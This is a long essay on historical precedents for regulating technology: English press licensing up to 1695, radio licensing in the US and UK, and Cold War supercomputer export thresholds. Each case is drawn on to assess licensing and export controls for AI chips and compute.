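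The Act did hold printing back to some extent. Robertson (2020), in *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered*, reports between 1,372 and 1,457 titles in each of four sample years from 1670 to 1687, an average of 1,749 a year for 1691 to 1694, and a high of 3,001 in 1715. London had close to seventy printing houses within ten years of the Act's end. Some of this growth had other causes. Output was already rising before 1695, religious toleration had brought new authors into print, and a 1694 law made elections more frequent. But newspapers multiplied as soon as the Act expired, which is hard to explain unless licensing had been suppressing them.

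### Milton and Locke

John Milton published the most famous argument against licensing half a century before licensing ended. *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet addressed to Parliament, attacked the licensing ordinance passed the year before. Milton argued that licensing was an invention of the Catholic Inquisition, that it insulted authors, and that it would shut out truths nobody had yet discovered. He also argued that people become virtuous by meeting bad ideas and rejecting them, and that truth would beat error in a fair contest. He still wanted the law to punish harmful books after publication, and would not have tolerated Catholic ones. Parliament kept its ordinance. In 1693 the freethinker Charles Blount reissued a shortened version of the argument, signed with Milton's initials, but Parliament renewed the Licensing Act that year.

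In December 1694 the philosopher John Locke circulated a memorandum against the Act among friends in Parliament. He wrote that people should be free to print whatever they might say aloud, and should answer for it afterwards if it broke the law. He compared "gagging a man for fear he should talk heresy or sedition" to imprisoning everybody who might commit treason. Modern free-speech law still distinguishes between restraining speech in advance and punishing it afterwards.

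Much of the memorandum is about the book trade. Locke called the Stationers "lazy" and "ignorant", and complained that their monopoly on ancient authors produced expensive, badly printed editions while the Dutch sold books much more cheaply. He suggested ending ownership of a text 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing. The only restraint he wanted on printing was a rule that every book carry the name of a printer or bookseller, who would be responsible for its contents unless he could produce the person who had supplied the text.

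### The Commons' reasons

In January 1695 a Commons committee recommended renewing the Act, but the House refused on 11 February without a formal vote. The Lords put the Act back into a bill that extended several expiring laws. On 17 April Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament and an old friend of Locke's, read out eighteen reasons for rejecting the Lords' change. *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*, on British History Online, reproduces the reasons in full.

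The Commons first complained that the Act "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made". They said it set no penalty for seditious books, which the ordinary courts could already punish, but imposed heavy penalties in matters that did not concern Church or State.

Four of the reasons deal with imports. Members thought other ports had as good a right as London to trade in books. A customs officer couldn't open a packet of books until a stationer and a scholar chosen by the bishops had arrived. The Act set no deadline for them to come, so the books might rot and the importer might go bankrupt in the meantime. The officer also couldn't know that a packet held books without opening it.

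Many of the others concern the guild and its monopoly. The Company controlled the printing of most classical authors, and the Act banned imports of the same works, so scholars had to pay high prices for inaccurate editions. The Company could block harmless books, or register other people's work as its own. The Act limited the number of workmen in printing and type-founding, yet forced master printers to hire journeymen for whom they had no work. It fined a smith £5 for making press parts without telling the Company, even if he did not know what they were for.

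Only two of the eighteen objections are plainly about liberty. One is that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining them. If James II, the Catholic king overthrown in 1688, had still been king, the censors would have counted books against Catholicism as offensive. The other is that messengers could search anyone's house, by day or night, on suspicion that it held unlicensed books. The objections about blocking harmless books and about unlimited licensing fees come close. But the Commons did not claim anywhere that people have a right to print without permission.

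### The historians' dispute

Thomas Macaulay, the Victorian historian, thought Parliament had freed the press almost by accident. He observed that "not a word is said" on whether unlicensed printing was a blessing or a curse. Deazley largely agrees, and quotes a later historian, J. P. Kenyon, who attributed the decision to the Company's hold over the trade "rather than any abstract love of freedom". Free Speech History's *1695* similarly presents Locke as lobbying against high prices and house searches, not for a free press.

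Robertson disputes this. Eleven lords protested in 1693 that the Act left learning at the mercy of a "mercenary, and perhaps ignorant Licenser". Edmund Bohun, a licenser who lost his post that year, recorded in his diary that his enemies wanted "unlicensed printing, or the liberty of the press". In 1694 a member of Parliament told Bohun that one side of the House opposed any restraint. Robertson also points out that cheap books matter to freedom, because people need to be able to read as well as print. The Commons wrote their list of reasons to persuade the Lords, who wanted to keep the Act, so it may leave out what many members thought.

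It is uncertain how much of this was Locke's doing. The Commons' complaints about classical authors, searches and vague wording all have parallels in his memorandum, and Clarke could well have passed his arguments to the Commons. But petitioners had made similar complaints in 1693, so Locke may have been organising grievances that were already common.

The replacement bill weakens Robertson's case. The day the Commons refused to renew the Act, they also told a committee under Clarke to draft another press law. *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)* (Deazley 2008) shows that the new bill still required books on religion, law, history and affairs of state to be approved before printing. According to Mark Goldie, Locke himself wanted no such approval, and *Locke the Censor, Locke the Anti-Censor* (Kemp 2019) endorses that reading. Most of the Commons evidently had no firm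 objection to licensing in principle.

That bill failed mainly because it did nothing to protect the Stationers' ownership of their titles. The Stationers, whose guild had enforced licensing for over a century, told the Commons that the bill would leave them "utterly ruined". Their opposition helped to defeat it, and it was still in committee when the session ended.

Kazan's thesis offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Kazan argues that the arguments against licensing barely changed, but economic and political changes made people more receptive to them. Kazan points to growing doubts about the king's right to grant monopolies and to new institutions of public credit after 1694. Milton's argument failed in 1644 and again in 1693, which fits Kazan's account. Party politics probably mattered too. Each party had seen the other in power, and the Commons' remark about James II shows that members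 were thinking about who might appoint the next licenser.

On balance, the Act ended mainly because of commercial grievances, but arguments about liberty did more than those grievances to prevent its return. Deazley counts twelve attempts to regulate the press by statute in the ten years from February 1695, beginning with Clarke's bill. Only one passed, a law against blasphemy. When a press bill failed in 1699, William Cowper, a member who attended the debate, reported that the Commons thought it "contrary to the Liberty of a free people" to let anyone judge what was fit to publish. In 1704 the Archbishop of Canterbury complained that his own proposals had failed simply because they were "bills of restraint", even though they did not include licensing.

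### What replaced licensing

The government still punished authors and printers after publication. Truth was no defence to a charge of seditious libel, the crime of bringing the government into contempt. In 1720 the authorities executed John Matthews, a nineteen-year-old printer's apprentice, for producing a pamphlet in support of the exiled Stuarts. Historians disagree about how much power officials had lost. Deazley quotes the view that the secretaries of state kept all their old powers. Robertson replies that the government's own lawyers advised in May 1695 that officials could no longer search houses for presses under a general warrant, and needed sworn information about a particular case.

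Parliament also used taxes. The Stamp Act of 1712 put a duty on newspapers and short pamphlets and drove some out of business. Publishers soon avoided most of the duty by printing on slightly more paper, so that a newspaper counted as a pamphlet. Parliament did not close this loophole until 1725.

The booksellers got their property back through the Copyright Act of 1710, which protected new books for fourteen years, and for another fourteen if the author was still alive. Once the Act passed, they had much less reason to want a licenser.

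In 1799, during the war with revolutionary France, Parliament again began controlling printing equipment. The Unlawful Societies Act required anyone who owned a printing press or type to register it with a local official. Makers of presses and type had to keep records of their buyers, and printers had to put their names and addresses on their work and keep a copy. Printers did not need approval for what they printed. Parliament abolished the register in 1869, so it lasted more than twice as long as licensing under the 1662 Act. The register is a closer precedent for an AI chip register than licensing is, because it identified the owners of machines without requiring permission for each use.

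### What the case supports

This history is weaker evidence that controls are futile than the Commons' first complaint suggests. Evasion was widespread, but the growth of printing after 1695 indicates that licensing had also prevented a good deal of printing. Equipment controls were weak because a joiner and a smith could build a press together. No workshop can build the lithography machines that advanced chips require, so the failure to hold London to twenty printing offices is poor evidence about whether governments can limit the supply of chips.

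Some evidence supports the view that licensing delayed publication. Charles II refused to let Thomas Hobbes publish *Behemoth*, a history of the civil war, and it went unpublished for about a decade. But the Crown wanted to suppress dangerous books permanently, and had no plan for using any time it gained.

The power reading is most accurate about how officials use a control and least accurate about whether they can keep it. The Act gave licensers a vague standard and messengers a right to enter homes, and officials used the lack of a licence as grounds to punish the publication of books they disliked. Yet Parliament gave up licensing while the Lords, the bishops and the Stationers all still wanted some form of control.

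Parliament could end licensing without a repeal because the Act was temporary. It first ran for only two years, which Locke took as a sign that even its drafters knew how far it invaded people's liberty and property. Treadwell's *The stationers and the printing acts* dates its start to 10 June 1662 and its final expiry to 3 May 1695. Parliament had to renew it repeatedly, so either House could end it by refusing. Had the Act been permanent, the Commons would have needed the Lords to agree to a repeal, and the Lords had just tried to save it. The Lords gave way on 18 April, the day after Clarke read out the Commons' reasons.

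An expiry date doesn't always end a control. Parliament had already let the Act lapse once, in 1679, during a crisis over the succession to the throne. The next year Charles II issued a proclamation against unlicensed news, and Parliament revived the Act in 1685. Similarly, the US Congress let its main export control law expire in August 2001, but successive presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers until the Export Control Reform Act replaced the law in 2018.

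The 2018 Act has no expiry date. Sastry and colleagues recommend an annual review, but a limit would stay in force if officials neglected to review it. For the chip controls to end as press licensing did, Congress would have to give them an expiry date and stop presidents from using emergency powers to extend them.

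## How radio licensing survived disobedience

The United States has licensed radio transmitters since 1912, even though millions of people have at times ignored the rules. Unlike English press licensing, which ended when Parliament let the law expire, radio licensing is still in force. As the main surviving example of a licence on a general-purpose technology, it offers the best evidence on how much disobedience such a system can survive. It has lasted partly because regulators stopped requiring licences from the groups that ignored them most.

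### Why transmitters suit control

A transmitter can't operate in secret, because its signal reaches everyone in range. Inspectors can take a bearing on the signal from two places and find the transmitter where the lines cross. An illegal printer, by contrast, could work behind a locked door and leave his name off the book.

Other radio users also have their own reasons to want enforcement. Two stations on the same frequency disrupt each other's reception wherever their signals overlap, so a station that strays from its frequency harms people who notice at once and complain. As a court explained in *General Electric Co. v. Federal Radio Commission*, stations interfere with one another less by day, but the largest audiences listen between sundown and midnight. Stations therefore most wanted to broadcast when they interfered with one another most.

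Users who fear interference will even do some of the regulator's work. *Revolutionary Ideas for Radio Regulation* (Galbi, 2002) describes a 1971 rule that required American companies running microwave links to agree frequencies with their neighbours. In 1985 they went through this process about 15,000 times, and only 100 disputes were before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator. The FCC's power to impose a solution no doubt encouraged companies to settle.

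### The American collapse of 1926

Under the Radio Act of 1912, nobody could transmit across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. Offenders risked a fine of up to $500 and the loss of their equipment. Congress wrote the Act with ships' telegraphs in mind, before commercial broadcasting began, and gave the Secretary little discretion. In 1923 an appeals court ruled that the Secretary had to license anyone who met the Act's conditions, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US courts. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary, kept order largely by seeking the industry's cooperation at annual conferences.

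Zenith, a radio company in Illinois, was licensed to broadcast only on Thursdays from 10 p.m. to midnight, and only if General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. In December 1925 Zenith broadcast at another hour, on a wavelength its licence did not allow, and the government prosecuted. The federal district court in northern Illinois found for the company in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926). Judge Wilkerson reasoned that Congress had put the regulations in the Act itself and had given Hoover no power to add to them. To let Hoover divide time between Zenith and General Electric, Congress would have had to give him a standard for doing so, and the Act contained none. Wilkerson also refused to stretch a criminal law to cover conduct that it did not plainly forbid.

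The Attorney General's office soon took the same view. Stations could now ignore the frequencies, power limits and hours in their licences, and Hoover still had to license every newcomer. Broadcasters scrambled for the best channels, built new stations and claimed wavelengths as their property. The Federal Judicial Center describes widespread interference.

Congress closed the gap within a year. In December 1926 it made licence holders waive any claim to own a wavelength. The Radio Act of February 1927 then created the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, which could assign frequencies, transmitting power and hours. Holders of the old licences had 60 days before penalties applied, according to the U.S. Code.

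Hoover had considerable acceptance but no lawful authority, so a single company was able to end his control of radio by fighting him in court. But broadcasters still needed someone to keep rivals off their frequencies, which helps explain why Congress could restore control so quickly.

Breaches stayed common under the new law. Galbi reports that in 1932 government monitors found 491 of the 625 broadcasting stations (79 per cent) off their assigned frequency. Drifting equipment, rather than defiance, probably caused much of this. Officials mostly responded with technical advice, and their annual reports mention no fines. Inspectors visited broadcasters about twice a year on average, but inspected only 2 per cent of the 30,374 amateur stations. The system could tolerate so many breaches because officials knew who the broadcasters were and the broadcasters wanted to stay on the air.

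### British listeners who built their own sets

Britain licensed receivers as well as transmitters. A receiver isn't meant to send out a signal, so inspectors couldn't find one by listening for it, and most sets didn't interfere with neighbours' reception. The government wanted the licence mainly to raise revenue and protect British manufacturers. From November 1922, a listener paid ten shillings a year and had to use a set bearing the mark of the British Broadcasting Company, a consortium of set makers that received half the fee.

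Many people built their own sets instead. The Postmaster General, who ran the scheme, could license experimenters, but in April 1923 he told the Commons that he could not license other home builders without the company's consent (Hansard, 1923). Wireless Weekly (1923) predicted that people would disobey any rule against making their own sets. *Home-Made Wireless* (1923), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Dominion, called the builders "listening-in pirates" and said that about 50,000 of them were likely to apply for a licence if they could get one.

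That estimate was far too low. Radio Broadcast's *The Story of Broadcasting in England* (1925), by Brown, a Post Office official who had administered the scheme, describes the settlement of October 1923. For the rest of that month, anyone with an unlicensed set could buy an "interim licence" for fifteen shillings and have their past unlicensed use forgiven. The company received twelve shillings and sixpence of each fee. About 200,000 people bought one. The government also introduced a permanent constructor's licence at the same price, for people who promised not to knowingly use foreign parts. It outsold the original licence by about two to one.

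By the end of 1923 the Post Office had issued about 527,000 receiving licences, 405,000 of them in the last three months, according to Hansard (1924). Some of these must have gone to new listeners, so the rush doesn't measure past evasion. But the home builders evidently had little objection to paying, since they paid 50% more than owners of approved sets. They had objected to a rule that gave them no lawful way to do what they were already doing. The government had also reserved the right to offer everyone a uniform ten-shilling licence from January 1925. By February of that year the number of licences had reached 1.2 million, Radio Broadcast reported.

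### The offshore stations

In March 1964 Radio Caroline began broadcasting pop music from a ship off Essex, just outside British waters. The BBC played little pop, partly because of limits on how many records it could broadcast. A Gallup poll found that more than 6 million of the 19 million adults within range had listened to Caroline in its first three weeks (The National Archives, 2017). Other stations followed on ships and disused sea forts. Galbi estimates that a station cost about half a million dollars to build and made perhaps a quarter of a million a month in profit.

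The government's main complaint was interference. Tony Benn, the Postmaster General, told the Commons that in February 1965 a lightship could not send an urgent report to shore for about half an hour because both its frequencies were blocked. A pirate station was blocking only one of them. Johnnie Walker, a disc jockey on Caroline, later dismissed the claims of interference as "government spin". Benn also accused the stations of stealing music by paying no royalties, but Walker said they had offered to pay and the record companies had refused.

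Britain had little power over a foreign ship on the high seas, so Parliament made it a crime for people under its jurisdiction to help one broadcast. The *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967* banned British subjects from broadcasting from the ships. It also made it an offence to deliver food to a ship, advertise on it, repair its transmitter or publish its programme times. Offenders faced up to two years in prison. The Act took effect at midnight on 14 August 1967, and every station except Caroline closed. Caroline had lost most of its advertising, and its two ships stopped broadcasting in March 1968 because of money troubles.

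The BBC launched Radio 1, a pop service, on 30 September 1967 and hired several of the pirates' disc jockeys. The ban had already closed most of the pirate stations, but Radio 1 probably helped to keep them closed by giving listeners a legal substitute. Pirate radio returned when a later audience had no such substitute. Google Arts & Culture's *British Pirate Radio* describes stations that broadcast from bedrooms and tower blocks from the 1980s onwards and came to play jungle, garage and grime, which licensed stations largely ignored. Officials often raided them, and in 1990 Parliament introduced prison terms of up to two years, but new stations kept appearing. Unlike the earlier offshore stations, they could set up in an ordinary flat and did not need a supply ship.

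### Citizens band radio

Citizens band, or CB, is short-range two-way radio for the general public. The FCC opened its main band in 1958, on frequencies that suited cheap sets, and intended it for small businesses and necessary personal messages. Users had to hold a licence and give their call sign, and from 1965 the rules banned idle chat. In the 1970s truckers took up CB to warn one another about police speed checks, and millions of motorists followed. Monthly licence applications rose from 23,000 in January 1973 to 513,000 in January 1976, according to Bradley (1976) in *Citizens Band Radio Digest*.

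Many others never applied for a licence. *Rebel Convoys* estimates that at most half of CB users had one. The General Accounting Office's *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975) found no reliable national figure, but reported that when FCC inspectors checked trucks fitted with CB, nearly 57 per cent of the operators were unlicensed. On the air, people called themselves "Silver Fox" or "Bootlegger" instead of giving a call sign.

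The FCC planned thirteen travelling teams to find violators but had money for only four. A team could take an hour to locate one person. From 1972 to 1974 the FCC imposed $488,000 in fines and collected about $106,000. It had no power to fine people without a licence, so it usually sent them a warning letter. Drivers who took out a licence were therefore easier to punish than those who didn't.

The regulator then gave way in stages. In 1975 it cut the price of a five-year licence from $20 to $4 and removed chat from the list of forbidden uses. It later stopped charging for licences, and in 1983 it abolished individual CB licences. About six million were then in force, including those for a smaller service for radio-controlled devices. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Citizens Band Radio* gives more weight to a court ruling against the licence fees than to disobedience. The two explanations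 are compatible, because a regulator that can't charge for millions of licences has to find other money to process them.

The FCC kept its limits on channels and power, and it had banned the sale and use of amplifiers for CB sets. Some of these amplifiers cost under $85 and boosted a signal to ten times the legal limit. The FCC moved control from the user towards the device and its seller. It had also considered making every new set transmit an identification code. Officials warned that most sets in use would lack this feature for six to eight years, that owners would have to re-register a set after each resale, and that some people would alter their sets to defeat the feature. Any scheme for tracking AI chips after they are sold faces similar problems.

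### When regulators gave way

These episodes suggest that regulators keep control when violators are few, visible and harmful to other users, and give in when violators are numerous, use cheap equipment and do almost no harm. The number of violators roughly fits this pattern, but the harm they caused fits it less well.

CB users did considerable harm. The General Accounting Office counted 31,000 complaints about them in one year, 55 per cent of all the radio interference complaints the FCC received. They disrupted televisions and telephones, and inspectors had caught them using 84 frequencies that belonged to government agencies and other users. They also harmed one another. In a survey of businesses with CB licences, 62 per cent said that half or fewer of their calls got through at the first attempt. The FCC gave way despite this harm because catching one violator took so long and made so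 little difference.

The offshore stations fit the pattern in their number and visibility, but the evidence that they harmed other users was weak. Their popularity didn't protect them, because the government could prosecute the few suppliers and advertisers they depended on.

The FCC might have dropped CB licences even without disobedience. In 1996 it also ended individual licences for many ship and aircraft radios. Those licences covered about 581,000 ships and 131,000 aircraft and had caused no comparable trouble. The FCC (2010) later said it authorises most personal radio through general rules because there are so many devices. Large numbers of devices can make individual licences not worth administering even when people obey, and mass disobedience then speeds up the decision to drop them.

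### Licences as a lever over content

Civil libertarians object that whoever can refuse a station its frequency can influence what it broadcasts. The early American record supports them. Congress created the Federal Radio Commission after a crisis over interference, but Galbi finds that of the 242 investigations of broadcasters it opened on its own initiative in 1932, 156 concerned programmes and only 54 concerned technical operating rules. Four decades later, the Watergate tapes documented the Nixon administration's attempts to muzzle broadcasters, as Krasnow recounts in *The Politics of Broadcast Regulation*. Officials can influence broadcasts without revoking a licence, because a station that needs a renewal has reason to be careful.

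The standard defense of radio licensing is the scarcity argument. It holds that there are fewer usable frequencies than applicants, so somebody must choose among the applicants, and that it is reasonable to choose those who will serve the public best. The Supreme Court relied on the limited number of frequencies in a 1933 opinion, reprinted in NAB Reports, a broadcasters' bulletin. It used similar reasoning in 1943 to uphold rules on radio networks, and in 1969 to uphold a rule that gave people a right to reply to personal attacks on the air.

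Scarcity justifies some system for allocating frequencies, but it doesn't follow that officials should judge programmes. Land is scarce too, and people buy it. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett 1995) describes proposals by Leo Herzel in 1951 and Ronald Coase in 1959 for the government to auction frequencies. An auction would favour applicants with money, but officials would not need to ask what applicants planned to broadcast. Congress did not authorise auctions until 1993, and they had raised $20 billion by April 1996.

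*The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* estimates that the licences of 492 American television stations in 1975 were worth about $17 billion in 1985 dollars. The government had given them away. Like the Stationers' monopoly, these licences gave established broadcasters a reason to defend licensing, and they gave each station a lot to lose if it offended the regulator.

### Comparing data centres with transmitters

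Like broadcasting stations, large AI data centres are big, expensive, hard to hide and few enough for inspectors to visit. But an inspector can also learn what a station is sending by listening to its signal. Electricity use can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a dangerous model or recommending films. To find out, the inspector would need the owner's cooperation or access to the machines. Small batches of chips are more like the British receivers of 1923, because they are harder to find than a data centre.

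The number of relevant machines may also grow. CB licensing became unmanageable after cheap sets reached the public, and better algorithms could make AI licensing unmanageable too. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a rate at which compute needs halve about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that needs 1,000 chips now would need one chip in less than seven years, though the trend may not hold for that long. Licensing everyone able to reach a fixed level of capability could start with a few dozen companies and end with millions of people. Licensing only the largest data centres would stay manageable but would ignore what smaller owners can do. Sastry and colleagues, who propose exempting small-scale computing, make the same choice that the FCC made in 1983.

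The comparison is weakest on harm to other users. One company's training run doesn't interfere with another's, so other companies don't have that reason to complain. A company that obeys the rules might still report a rival that cheats, but for commercial reasons, and only if it finds out. The people at risk from a dangerous model are the general public, who can't detect it and may not be harmed until much later. Broadcasters also get protection from interference in return for obeying, whereas a compute licence only lets data centre owners use machines they have already paid for.

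The scarcity argument does not transfer well to AI computing either. AI chips are often in short supply, but buyers can compete for them on price, and data centres do not need a regulator to keep them from interfering with each other. A government that licenses AI computing has to justify doing so by the danger of what people might do with it. Judging that danger may mean examining the work itself, which would make the regulator more like a licenser of books than an engineer assigning frequencies.

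The offshore stations are a closer precedent for the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. In both cases, a government that could not easily control users abroad imposed obligations on their suppliers. This worked against Radio Caroline because the station could not replace the advertisers it lost. Chinese AI companies have more alternatives, including Huawei chips and Chinese government funding.

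## Whether performance limits on computers keep working

Radio regulators stopped licensing individual sets once the sets became cheap and common. Export officials faced a similar problem with computers and responded by raising the speed above which a sale needed a licence. In 1991 the United States and Japan set this threshold at 195 million operations a second. By 2002 the American threshold for sales to China was 190 billion. The increase could mean that the control kept pace with the technology, or that officials gave it up in stages. The American rules on AI chips also use performance thresholds, so the computer controls are their closest precedent.

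### CoCom's lists, vetoes and exceptions

Performance limits on computers began as part of a wider embargo. The United States and its allies coordinated it through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which lasted from 1949 to 1994 and eventually had seventeen members, including Japan and most of NATO. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes CoCom as an informal "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that preferred not to publicize their discrimination against the Soviet bloc.

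CoCom members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A government that wanted to allow the sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the other members for an exception, and any of them could veto it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, has no such veto. Each member decides for itself, and may even sell an item that another member has just refused to sell (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*).

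CoCom's veto was less strict in practice than on paper. During the détente of the 1970s, members sought thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

The best-known diversion came in the early 1980s, when Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied computer-controlled milling equipment that Soviet shipyards used to make quieter submarine propellers. According to Galeev and Sastry, the Norwegian paperwork described the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese paperwork as older models that CoCom didn't list. Toshiba at first turned the Soviet buyers down, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar machines. The French government defended those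 sales partly by arguing that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits. Sellers can use that defence against any numerical limit, because a machine just over the line is hardly more dangerous than one just under it.

### Whether the embargo worked

Galeev and Sastry qualify their favourable verdict at length. Of the seventeen members, only the United States controlled what happened to its goods after the first sale, and the early lists even covered typewriters.

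Lind and Mastanduno make three criticisms: the control lists kept growing, the Soviet Union got the technology anyway, and the embargo set allies against one another. Personal computers are one example of the growth. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its partners to tighten restrictions on them. The Defense Department still insisted on controls in 1984, when the Economist observed that anybody could buy one "at a thousand different places". By the early 1980s, the KGB had about 1,000 officers assigned to stealing foreign technology. The United States sanctioned the suppliers after the Toshiba and Kongsberg sales, and its attempts to apply American law to allied firms caused several political crises.

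The estimates of what CoCom achieved are poor. The official who ran the Defense Department's export controls wrote in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The two figures for the 1970s are hard to reconcile, and both came from a department that wanted strict controls. If officials couldn't agree on the size of the lead, they couldn't say how much of it CoCom had produced.

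Controls on the fastest computers have a better record. In *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart judged these controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. Only a few such machines existed, nearly all of them American. Lind and Mastanduno's criticisms are therefore weaker against this narrow control, which most resembles a limit on AI chips, than against the broad lists.

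### From named machines to a number

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two countries that made supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. At first they listed the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 they switched to a score called MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which officials calculated from a machine's hardware without running any program.

The law soon treated workstation makers as supercomputer companies. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. The administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS that year, but Japan would accept only 1,500. From 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers, the third of which included China, Russia and India. The table draws on McLoughlin and Fergusson and on Goodman and colleagues.

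| Date of agreement or announcement | Limit in MTOPS | Sales affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers, as defined with Japan |
| Early 1994 | 1,500 | The same |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers; 7,000 for civilian buyers | Third-tier countries |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers; 12,300 for civilian buyers | Third-tier countries |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | Third-tier countries |
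| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Third-tier countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Third-tier countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Third-tier countries |

The limit for civilian buyers in these countries rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months on average. It stayed at 7,000 for the first three and a half years, and the whole increase came in the next two and a half. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and proposed indexing them to the state of the technology, but presidents continued to decide each increase separately.

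### Which computers officials could still control

Goodman and colleagues tried to replace this bargaining with a method. They argued that a limit makes sense only if some important military work needs a fast computer, some hostile country can do that work, and governments can control the computers in question. The limit should then fall between two bounds.

The lower bound was the speed of the fastest machine that governments couldn't realistically control. Whether they could control a machine depended on its size, how many the maker sold, and who sold them. Digital Equipment Corporation, for instance, sold directly only to large corporate customers and left other sales to dealers and resellers, so no single company knew where all of Digital's machines went. Buyers could also get some machines in a small configuration and add processor boards later. Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound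 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

The upper bound was the speed needed for the least demanding military work above the lower bound. They found a group of weapons research tasks starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield tasks, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against cruise missiles, starting at about 10,000. As ordinary computers reached the speed each task needed, the control would lose its purpose for that task. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the example of the F-22 fighter, which American engineers designed on a 958-MTOPS Cray. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS.

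The study recommended a review at least once a year and warned that the whole approach could fail if the industry moved to "uncontrollable building blocks" that buyers could combine. When Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer revisited the question in 1998, their *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* found the controls still viable "although much weaker than in the past". It had become hard to name a vital task that a hostile country would attempt and that a controllable computer would make much easier.

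The General Accounting Office (GAO) doubted the evidence that fast computers were easy to get. Its September 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*, reported that third-tier countries couldn't freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that American makers had reported no sales lost to foreign rivals there. This only partly contradicts Goodman and colleagues, because GAO asked whether a foreign company could supply the machine, while they mostly asked whether anyone could keep track of American machines once dealers had them. Some evidence supported their worry. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory after Washington had refused to license such sales, and a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun computer to a Chinese military institute without a licence.

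GAO's stronger complaint was that officials adopted the part of the method about availability and largely ignored the part about military use. In August 2000 the White House set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because it expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), an earlier government study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers up to the new limit, including 47 between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report to Congress discussed 22. The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched a popular server with 32 processors, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for a more thorough justification.

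A limit set this way keeps pace with the market, but it can't be used to determine what a rival is unable to do. Officials never worked out what they were giving up when they released those machines, though they might have been right to release all of them, since a control on goods that anyone can buy only inconveniences the people who apply for licences.

### How clusters undid the measure

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers linked by a network, with software that divides a large calculation among them. Each computer can fall well below an export limit while the group far exceeds it. GAO reported in 2000 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit for China and Russia. The report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a third-tier country.

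In 1986 India's weather bureau got an American Cray supercomputer under conditions that kept the country's scientists away from it. Indian institutes responded by building their own machines from parts on open sale. Their Param 8600 of 1992 combined 64 processing nodes made from Western chips. India installed more than 30 Param systems at home and abroad, including in Canada, Germany and Britain. The restriction had encouraged India to build a substitute, but the substitute still depended on foreign chips.

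Clusters also had weaknesses. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without the maker's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The House Select Committee (1999) that investigated technology transfers to China noted that results depended on the task and the programmer's skill, and that nobody had yet shown how much effort running major defence programs on clusters would take. A cluster's MTOPS total therefore overstated what its owner could do with it.

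The score was also unreliable for single machines. It depended heavily on processor speed and ignored how quickly data moved between the processor, memory and other processors. Specialists who met in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the score by a factor of two.

GAO listed possible replacements, including a limit on the equipment that connects computers to one another. Industry representatives thought governments could control only the most advanced networking products, because the rest were cheap and widely available. The United States eventually changed the unit for measuring performance instead. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) records that officials were by then using weighted teraflops, which count trillions of arithmetic operations per second and adjust for the type of machine. Critics had already objected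 that this would replace one measure of speed with another without solving the problem of clusters.

### The formula for AI chips

The October 2022 rules on AI chips revived the idea of controlling connections. They covered a chip only if it passed two tests, one for processing and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The processing score, which officials now call total processing performance, is

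score = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length stops a maker from changing the score just by quoting a different kind of operation. Nvidia's A100 performs about 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. The A100 also exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit on the second test, so exporters needed a licence to sell it to China.

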